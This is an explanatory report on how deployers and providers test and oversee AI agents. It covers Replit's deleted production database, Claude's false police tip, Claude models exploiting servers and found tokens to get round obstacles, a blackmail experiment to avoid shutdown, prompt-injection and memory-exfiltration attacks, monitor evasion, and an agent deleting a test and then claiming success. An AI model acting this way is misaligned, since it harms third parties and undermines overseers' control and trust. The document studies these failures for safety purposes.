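Two days after Lemkin's public complaint, Masad announced that Replit had started to separate development databases from production ones automatically. The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions or on anyone noticing a violation.

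### A false tip to the police

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on October 9, 2026. Its best-known case began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

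Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

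| | Replit | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Build an app around a database of contacts | Invent and perform example tasks on random web pages |
| Limits in the instructions | Freeze the code; show every change first | No logins, accounts, personal data, purchases or destructive submissions |
| Action | Deleted the live database | Sent police an invented witness account |
| Who noticed | The customer | Anthropic, while reviewing its own logs |
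| When | On returning to the project | After 72 days |
| Main change | Separate development and production databases | No live internet in internal evaluations until new monitoring proves reliable |

Most of Anthropic's other cases were what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's scientific tool, so it exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. During a researcher's statistics project, it also used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

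### Why the action alone is not enough

Deleting a database, submitting a form and making a query with an access token are all normal parts of somebody's work. Whether an agent misbehaves by doing them depends on whether someone entitled to give permission had given it, so an inspector can't classify these actions from a list of them alone. The property to verify is therefore something like "This agent never changes or sends anything without authorisation".

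The two incidents involve different failures of authorisation. Lemkin had given the agent an explicit order, which it disobeyed. Anthropic had not prohibited Claude from submitting forms, so Claude might have passed a check of whether it followed its instructions to the letter. But the police had not agreed to receive test submissions, and Anthropic could not agree on their behalf.

A model can also be wrong about what its operator has authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. According to SecurityWeek, Claude treated the systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning in the fourth case, and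 raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. This reasoning would have looked fairly sensible to anyone with the same false information, so someone had to check the network connection to find the error.

Nobody can avoid this problem by listing every permitted action in advance, because a user who knew every step the agent would take would have little need for an agent. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which an agent has when it chooses its own means.

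Willison (2026) gives a harmless example in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*. He asked Claude Fable 5 to find out why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared in his software, then left his computer. When he returned, the model was opening browser windows to reproduce the fault, although he hadn't told it to use a browser. This fascinated him, but the same initiative on a computer logged in to a company's bank account could worry its owner.

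Severity also depends on the setting. A deletion may take an afternoon to repair if there is a tested backup, but it can close a business if there is none. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether the deleted data could be restored, and a model provider would have had no way to know. A deployer knows only if it has tried to restore its data.

### Why the deployer's knowledge is not enough either

Even a deployer that knows exactly what it has authorised an agent to do can't easily learn how often the agent will go beyond that, because serious violations may be too rare to appear in one company's records. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses.

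If the true rate is one in 10,000, a small firm that collects 500 responses has about a 5% chance of seeing even one attempt, so it can learn very little from seeing none. A provider that examines ten million responses would expect about 1,000 attempts, enough to study what triggers them and to test whether new training reduces them.

Providers can also create the circumstances on purpose. In one set of Anthropic's tests, the rate of destructive actions was 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview, which is useful to someone choosing between them. But in another test, set in Claude Code with the opening of the model's work already written, Mythos Preview was destructive 18% to 25% of the time. Because the rate varies this much between tests, a deployer can't copy a single figure into its own risk assessment.

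A model can also do very well on a test that doesn't cover the relevant failure. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude found in a simulated company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information to stop them. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on that evaluation, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. But Haiku 4.5 also sent the false tip. The fact that a model never blackmails anyone doesn't ensure that it will leave alone a form it shouldn't fill in.

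The best available estimate of an agent's risk in a particular setting combines the provider's measurements with the deployer's information. The provider can report whether a model tends to work around obstacles and roughly which kinds of obstacle lead to this. The deployer can add how often those obstacles occur in its work, which actions it has permitted and how much harm each mistake would do. Neither has to share all its data. A provider could publish results for many types of task, and a deployer could describe its permissions in a form that an automated test can read.

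### When the provider is also the deployer

On this account, Anthropic should have been in the best possible position. It had trained Claude, written the instructions, run the agents and stored the transcripts. It also knew about the tendency, having written in its April 2026 risk report that Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 could sometimes take concerning actions to work around obstacles. Anthropic still took 72 days to find the police tip and another nine or ten to inform the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

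The order in which Anthropic reviewed its transcripts is part of the explanation. Anthropic began in July 2026 with cybersecurity evaluations, where it expected the most serious incidents, and only later covered tests that gave Claude internet access on purpose (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). A task about random web pages was a low priority. This order was sensible, but it meant that nobody was watching the less alarming runs as they happened.

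The volume of transcripts also made incidents hard to find, even for a company that had all the records. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from security exercises but missed some that had internet access. The company found those in August, while collecting material for METR, and they revealed a break-in from seven months earlier, in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

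More searching would not have solved everything, because the instructions for the web task didn't say clearly what Claude could do to other people's websites. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. The company adds that users give models ambiguous tasks every day, so clear instructions can't be the only defence. An automated reviewer can't check an action against an unwritten limit either.

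The affected organisations could not be relied on to notice either. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two of those Claude broke into during the security exercises had not noticed. The police had the tip in their records, but it looked like any other anonymous spam. They had evidence of harm but none that an AI model had caused it, while Anthropic had evidence of the model's role but none of the harm.

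So a company that has both kinds of knowledge can still miss a wrong action. Someone has to write down what was authorised, link it to the record of actions and read the result in time to act on it. Anthropic was mostly missing work that it could have done earlier, so "only" applies there in the weakest of its three meanings.

Anthropic has since tried to shorten the delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects any of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case in the October report when the company tested them. That test was necessary but easy, because the developers already knew those cases. Catching unfamiliar cases is harder, and the report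 doesn't help outsiders estimate how many the tools would catch, since it omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed.

### Prompt injection

Unlike the earlier failures, a prompt injection involves an outside attacker, who puts instructions into something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The user may be honest, whereas the customers in the espionage campaign were not. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the text of the web page through the same channel, and has to infer which parts have authority.

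Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, gives success rates for these attacks by type of product and number of attempts. In a coding environment, none succeeded, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on, the results were much worse:

| Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
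| 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| 200 | On | 57.1% |

Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so its current products may have lower rates. The gap between the two environments is more informative, because the model was the same in both. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have thought the problem was solved.

The figures for repeated attempts also contain a clue about why averages don't carry over. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 86% of the time:

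1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

The measured rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts, probably because attempts succeeded easily in some test scenarios and almost never in others. A deployer can't tell from the average which kind of scenario its own product resembles.

The furniture shop's result would also depend on who can write to its agent. Anyone can send the shop 200 messages in an afternoon for free, so the figure for 200 attempts is more relevant. An agent that reads only documents by the firm's own staff gives an outsider far fewer chances to attack it. The model provider may see the messages but usually can't tell which came from trusted colleagues.

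Tools can also be dangerous in combination. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) describes getting Claude to send personal details about him to an outside server during a conversation that looked innocent. He considered the assistant's memory secure by itself, and the web-fetching tool was supposed to be read-only, but giving both to the same agent created the danger. A shop that connects its order database to an agent that also reads customers' emails creates its own combination, and no provider's test will have covered exactly that database, those emails and those permissions.

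The same success rate for injected instructions can lead to very different losses, depending on what the chatbot can do. If an injected instruction makes it recommend the wrong cushion, the shop may never care. If the chatbot can issue refunds, the same failure costs the shop money every time, and if it can export the customer list, a single failure can leak the whole list.

### What the makers of agents publish

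Deployers would find this easier if vendors published their own results, but most publish little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined the public documentation for 30 widely used agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

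An earlier edition by Casper and colleagues, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 agents. Only 13 had a formal safety policy, and fewer than one in ten had reported an external safety evaluation. The editions chose their agents differently, so comparing them won't reveal a trend. Both measured disclosure, so a vendor may have run tests that it kept private, but a deployer can't use those results.

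A model's system card can't describe tools that another company adds later, and the deployer may not know how the vendor's software chooses among them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that model providers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only with a particular combination of agent design, tools and operating environment. Risk management therefore has to continue after deployment.

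In an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a vending machine. The business improved substantially in Anthropic's offices with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The journalists may have tried harder to trick it, and two offices are too few for a firm conclusion. But a buyer who had relied on the results from Anthropic's offices would have been badly misled.

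Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the usual legal measures of performance fit agents. Accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance may have to balance several aims, with no single correct answer. They argue that robustness fits better but is hard to achieve in practice. Reed and colleagues, who take the regulator's perspective, conclude that supervision after the event stops working well as a way to manage risk when an agent can act before anyone reviews its decision.

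### Permissions, test environments and logs

A deployer can start by listing everything its agent is able to do, whether or not it is supposed to do it. For the furniture shop, the list might look like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Nothing to undo, but a leak is permanent | Only for the customer in the conversation |
| Refund up to €50 | Sometimes | Allowed, with a daily limit |
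| Refund more than €50 | Sometimes | An employee approves it |
| Email a customer | No | Only about an existing order |
| Delete customer records | Only from a backup | The agent has no access |

The refund software should enforce these rules. Lemkin had put his rules in the agent's instructions, and the agent didn't follow them. If the chatbot's account can't issue a refund above €50, the shop doesn't need to know how often the model would try. The shop should also revise the list regularly, because a software update can add a tool the shop didn't ask for.

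However, a review of the shop's own accounts can miss an agent's use of credentials that the shop didn't issue. Mythos 5, for example, used access tokens that it found in public settings files and that nobody at Anthropic had issued to it. To limit this, the shop can allow the agent to contact only approved websites and servers.

Next, the shop can run the agent in a test environment with invented customers and a copy of the refund system. It can plant a harmless injected instruction in a delivery note, such as a request to refund €1 to a test account, and count how often the agent obeys. It can announce a freeze on refunds and see whether the agent respects it. If the agent behaves correctly in 300 independent runs, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1% for situations like those it tested:

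(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A failure rate just below 1% may not be good enough, because at 2,000 requests a month it could still produce almost 20 bad actions. The test can therefore justify small refunds more easily than large ones. It also provides little evidence about requests that the shop didn't think to include, and the shop has to repeat it after every change of model, tools or instructions.

The test environment must also be unable to reach the real world. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026, after practice copies of the site failed to load. It is safer to stop the run when the copy fails. The deployer should enforce this in the network, since an agent that tends to work around obstacles may also try to work around a missing test page.

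After launch, the shop needs logs of what the agent did. The most reliable entries come from the systems it acted on, such as the payment company's list of refunds, because an agent's own summary can be wrong. Each entry should record the permission in force at the time, so that a program can flag any refund issued during a freeze without interpreting the conversation. A daily report may be enough for small refunds, but the shop has to check actions it can't reverse before the agent takes them.

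If the software firm keeps the logs, the shop should ask in its contract for access to them, and for warnings about failures that other customers have had.

These records may not show harm to people outside the company. An agent that contacts strangers can at least identify itself and include an address for complaints. Claude left the name and contact fields on the police form empty, so even a detective who had checked the spam folder would not have known whom to contact.

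## System cards and the model that customers actually receive

Before the furniture shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, someone there may read the system card for the underlying model. If that model is Claude Fable 5.1, the card dates from September 2026 and also covers Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and looser filters. Most of the card's results have little to do with selling furniture. The shop could check a few of the results itself but would have to trust Anthropic for others.

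| Result in the card | Can a customer repeat the test? | Value to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs | Yes, if Anthropic lets it use Mythos, because the test is public | Almost none |
| Fable's filters flagged the work in every cyber capability test that Anthropic tried | Partly, by sending Fable tasks from public tests | Little, unless shoppers ask about security |
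| Biologists gave the model's dangerous help a median score of 2 out of 4 | No, because it would need the experts' questions and an early version of the model | None |
| Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden side task without alerting a monitor in up to 22% of attempts | Only roughly, with a task and a monitor of its own | Some, if the chatbot can act through tools |

The shop wouldn't learn much about its own chatbot by repeating the public tests, because Anthropic has never seen the shop's refund policy and couldn't have tested whether the chatbot follows it.

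A system card can help a deployer reject a model, such as one that often obeyed injected instructions in the provider's tests. But the card's results are relevant only if the deployer receives the model that the provider tested.

### Matching a model to its card

A provider can change what customers receive without changing the model's name. It can retrain the weights, tighten a filter, revise the hidden instructions or send some requests to a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider doesn't disclose it.

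Two researchers examined nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosts, including Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure. Their scorecard for providers has 29 questions, such as whether customers can stay on one exact version and whether the provider announces changes in a model's behaviour. They scored hosts on four extra questions. One researcher did all the scoring, and the other checked whether the evidence supported it.

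The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, although Meta limited access to its service during part of the study, which made some of its practices hard to check. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the public can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
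| Safety results expressed in numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of how to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| A list of which exact version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the model answering requests is the one tested | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

To connect a safety evaluation with the model now in service, an outsider would have to link the model name returned with each reply, the exact version the provider tested, and the content policy for that version. None of the nine providers makes all of these links possible.

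Although OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is 40 pages long, it doesn't specify which dated version of the model produced its results. It gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines. A customer whose software requests a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, therefore can't tell from the card whether the results came from that version.

Anthropic came closest. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released version, which has a fixed name that customers can request. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the product. Customers also have to take Anthropic's word that the name returned with a reply matches the weights, instructions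 and filters that produced it.

The lack of a policy for each version probably matters least to the furniture shop, whose customers seldom ask for anything near the limits of a content policy. A change to the model after the shop has tested how its chatbot handles refunds could do the shop more harm.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a similar audit of seven model developers and six hosts, with slightly different requirements. The evaluation had to name a model version, customers had to be able to see a version identifier, and the provider had to state clearly which changes would lead it to repeat its tests or narrow its earlier claims. None of the 13 companies met all three requirements in their public documents.

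The two audits probably relied on many of the same documents, so the second adds less support than an independent experiment would. Neither shows that a provider secretly swapped a model. A company could keep excellent internal records and still score badly, because both audits measured only what outsiders can verify.

### Contracts that discourage testing

An outsider who can't match the documents could test the served model directly, but the provider's terms may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Of the six, only Cohere bans it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services for competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a rule, and news reports at the time mentioned benchmarking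 among Anthropic's concerns.

A furniture shop that tests its own chatbot isn't building a rival to Claude, so the broader rules probably don't affect it. The rules are a bigger risk for competing AI companies, which have some of the best staff and equipment for testing a model thoroughly. This is another case of barred access, because nothing technical stops these companies from running the tests.

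A provider can publish a lot without allowing others to check it. Cohere had the highest percentage score of the nine providers, after adjustment for questions that didn't apply to it, yet it has the explicit ban. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

### One name, several systems

Even if a customer is free to test a model, the results may soon go out of date. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. DeepSeek published release notes for these updates, but a customer that tested deepseek-chat once and never read the notes would have relied on results for a model it no longer used.

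What customers receive also depends on the host. By default, Azure applies content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Bedrock listed the model until September 10.

A host may also quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Rounding a weight from 0.2468 to 0.25 barely affects one calculation, but similar changes to billions of weights can alter a reply. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses how precisely it stores each model's weights. It serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format. Groq serves the same model but doesn't disclose the precision. If the shop got different answers from the two hosts, it couldn't tell whether rounding was the cause.

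*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* includes four small tests of deployed models. Behaviour varied between services offering DeepSeek V3, between languages within a single deployment, and over 30 days of repeated questions. The tests couldn't identify the causes because no public information linked the deployed systems to particular evaluated versions.

OpenAI has measured how much the system around a model can affect how it behaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on stored ChatGPT conversations, outside the live service. One fault they counted was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The test predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live service produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the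 error apparently came from differences between the test system and the live one rather than from changes in what users asked.

For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although the largest jumps occurred between models. OpenAI revised its instructions and other settings while each model was in service, and users' requests also changed, so the study can't separate the causes.

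The furniture shop could look for such changes by sending the same 200 typical questions every week and comparing the answers. If unacceptable answers rose from 2% to 8%, the shop would see about 16 instead of 4, which is hard to miss. A rise from 1% to 2% would mean about 4 instead of 2, which could easily be chance. The shop could detect a large change without the provider's help, but it would need the provider or host to explain the cause.

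Better labels would make the explanation easier. Replicate, another host in the sample, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents change. An auditor can record the hash during a test and request that version again later, but still has to trust Replicate to run the version it lists. Abraham and Bucknall would also require providers to log every change to instructions, filters, tools or routing, and to repeat their full evaluation after a large enough change in capabilities or refusals.

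So far these changes come in separate steps, and a tester can at least repeat the test after each one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models updated their weights continuously as they served users. For example, a coding assistant might learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, and start to refuse less over time without anyone releasing a new version or attacking it. An evaluation would then gradually lose its value, and testers would have no obvious date on which to repeat it.

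### Simulating a release

Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on old conversations because they wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. Most safety tests use difficult or invented prompts, which can show that a failure is possible but give little idea of how often it will happen in ordinary use. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
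2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use an AI grader to count each known kind, and treat its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the results.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving a user about tool use. They fixed their main forecasts before looking at the results from the live service.

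The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The researchers also compared the simulation with an older OpenAI test, which reuses prompts that have caused trouble before. In 13 comparisons where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the older test seven times.

The simulation had more trouble beating a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The two were about equally accurate overall, and the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in eight. A forecast is most useful in these categories, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

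The simulation has a clearer advantage with models that recognise tests. Asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore be less likely to pass the simulation. The method would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, although this is only one example and the fault was fairly common.

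Tools are harder to simulate. A new model might try to edit a file or send a network request, and letting it do so could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and a third model tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. With little help, the simulation fooled the third model 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

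The main forecasts are of limited use to the furniture shop. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files (such as a photograph of a broken chair), and all traffic from software that connects to OpenAI's models directly, as the shop's chatbot would. Even an accurate forecast for ChatGPT could be badly wrong for a chatbot that handles only complaints.

But the shop could use the method itself. Before switching models, it could take 3,000 old conversations, cut each one off after a shopper's message, have the new model reply using the shop's own instructions, and compare the replies with its refund policy. The shop would need only black-box access to the new model, the old conversations and a lawful basis for using them. It would have to replace the payment system with a copy, and it would learn about only one reply in each conversation, not how an argument with a persistent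 customer might develop.

Outside researchers don't have the shop's records or OpenAI's, but they can use conversations that people have agreed to publish. Williams and colleagues repeated their test on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat test correctly predicted which would behave better, a modest improvement on guessing.

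Public records can also show how existing products behave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding agent sessions, some from a public dataset and others from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of exaggerating success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then announced that it had finished converting the set. People who publish their sessions may not be typical users, so another company's rates could be higher or lower.

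### Three thousand trials without a failure

If the shop runs its 3,000 simulated conversations and finds no forbidden refunds, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it also works for calculations like the one for the shop's 300 agent tests.

If each conversation fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that would make this chance just 5%:

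(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With n = 3,000, the limit is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system would fail about 1,000 times in a million conversations.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
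| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

For a shop that handles 2,000 requests a month, a limit of 1 in 1,000 means at most about two bad refunds a month, which it may be able to afford. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could have the same test result and still face many failures every day. Providers therefore need far more trials than most of their customers, and they have far more conversations to draw on.

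As with the agent tests, the limit applies only to situations like those the shop tried. It also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them and finds none in 3,000 trials, the limit is about 2 in 1,000.

This approach cannot reliably detect very rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest oversampling the situations most likely to cause harm and correcting the estimate afterwards, but this works only if someone can guess what those situations are.

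### What the public version leaves out

Customers never see some of the evidence about a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August with some passages removed, covers catastrophic risks from the company's models for the period to July 15. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive form of misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with evidence that includes its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, details of how it trained the current models, and its own alignment assessment. A customer may have used earlier models too, but it can't check the rest of this evidence.

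Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. METR reviewed this part of the report using the internal version, which included non-public material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also gives low risk as its best guess, but attributes this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

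After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A customer who read only the public version could have overestimated the monitoring and would have had no way to discover the mistake.

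The reviewers relied entirely on the internal report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions after hearing its comments.

METR later got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

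The companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers have to trust METR for part of the reasoning, as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic. This is still an improvement, because METR isn't selling the model and publicly disagreed with the company on an important point.

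Customers' experience can also influence such reviews. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, it read five passages that were left out of the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Even so, METR said it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is useful evidence about obvious failures but much weaker evidence about subtle sabotage, which customers might not notice or might mistake for an ordinary bug.

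A safeguard can also work for customers and be missing elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure, in its August report, that its blocking filters for biological weapons didn't run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A customer that tested the filters through its own account could have found them working normally, but its tests wouldn't have covered the contractors' chats. Only someone with access to Anthropic's internal systems could have found the gap.

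### Whether tests of a model can ever be enough

Suppose a provider published all its evidence and never changed a model without notice. Its tests still couldn't establish how a customer's system would behave, according to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They express the argument as a function:

B = f(M, S, C)

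B is the behaviour of the deployed system, and M is the model's weights. S is everything built around the model, including its instructions, memory, documents and tools. C is the setting, which includes the users, the task and the people who supervise it.

In their example, two medical services use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The services behave differently even though the model is identical, so testing the model alone could not show which is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument about misuse, but this one also applies when everyone involved is honest.

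Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 benchmarks, most of them well known. None measured whether a model's answers help users check them, for example by giving sources or admitting uncertainty. Only one addressed whether users can control how the model reaches its answer, and only partly. The researchers chose what to look for, and they accept that specialists in another field might have chosen differently.

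They then tested three models with four sets of instructions, running 15 conversations for each combination, or 180 in total. They scored how well each answer helped the user verify it, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions that asked for this kind of help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 whatever the instructions. A company that switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-4o could therefore lose a safeguard even if it kept the same instructions.

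This experiment also suggests a reply to the argument. Before release, a provider can measure how a model responds to different instructions. It could run the same four sets of instructions on every new model and publish the results, and customers with similar instructions would learn something useful about their own systems.

Another objection is that the argument shows only that a test of the weights can't settle how every deployment will behave. Such a test can still show that some outcomes are much less likely. If a model can't design a working virus even with good tools and skilled help, a furniture shop's chatbot built on it probably can't either. Model tests are most informative about abilities that no ordinary customer's setup would add, and least informative about matters such as refunds, where the rules exist only in the deployment.

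Vishwarupe and colleagues consider two practical objections. One is that only tests of models are cheap and uniform enough to compare many companies' products. They reply that tests with comparable results can still measure the wrong thing, and they propose testing different models inside the same fixed setup. The other is that businesses already monitor their own systems. They agree, but note that figures such as clicks and completed tasks measure whether the business is getting what it wants, which may differ from what its users need. For example, the furniture shop's chatbot could close complaints quickly by wrongly telling people that they weren't entitled to a refund.

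OpenAI's simulation falls between testing a model alone and testing a finished product. Its forecasts were fairly good because OpenAI took realistic values for S and C from its own service. For the shop's chatbot, the shop and its software firm have most of that information. Vishwarupe and colleagues want every claim about alignment to state which setups it covers. A system card that did this might report how a model behaves as a customer-service assistant with a refund tool. The shop could then focus its own tests on its refund policy and on customers who make unusual requests.

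## The EU AI Act: who must check and who must tell

The EU AI Act makes some of these checks and disclosures compulsory. It divides these duties among companies that make general-purpose AI models (models that can do many distinct tasks and fit into many systems), companies that sell AI systems, and organisations that use them. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended several of these duties and postponed others.

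The most detailed requirements are for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, education and law enforcement. Medical software and other regulated products can also be high-risk if they need an outside assessment before sale.

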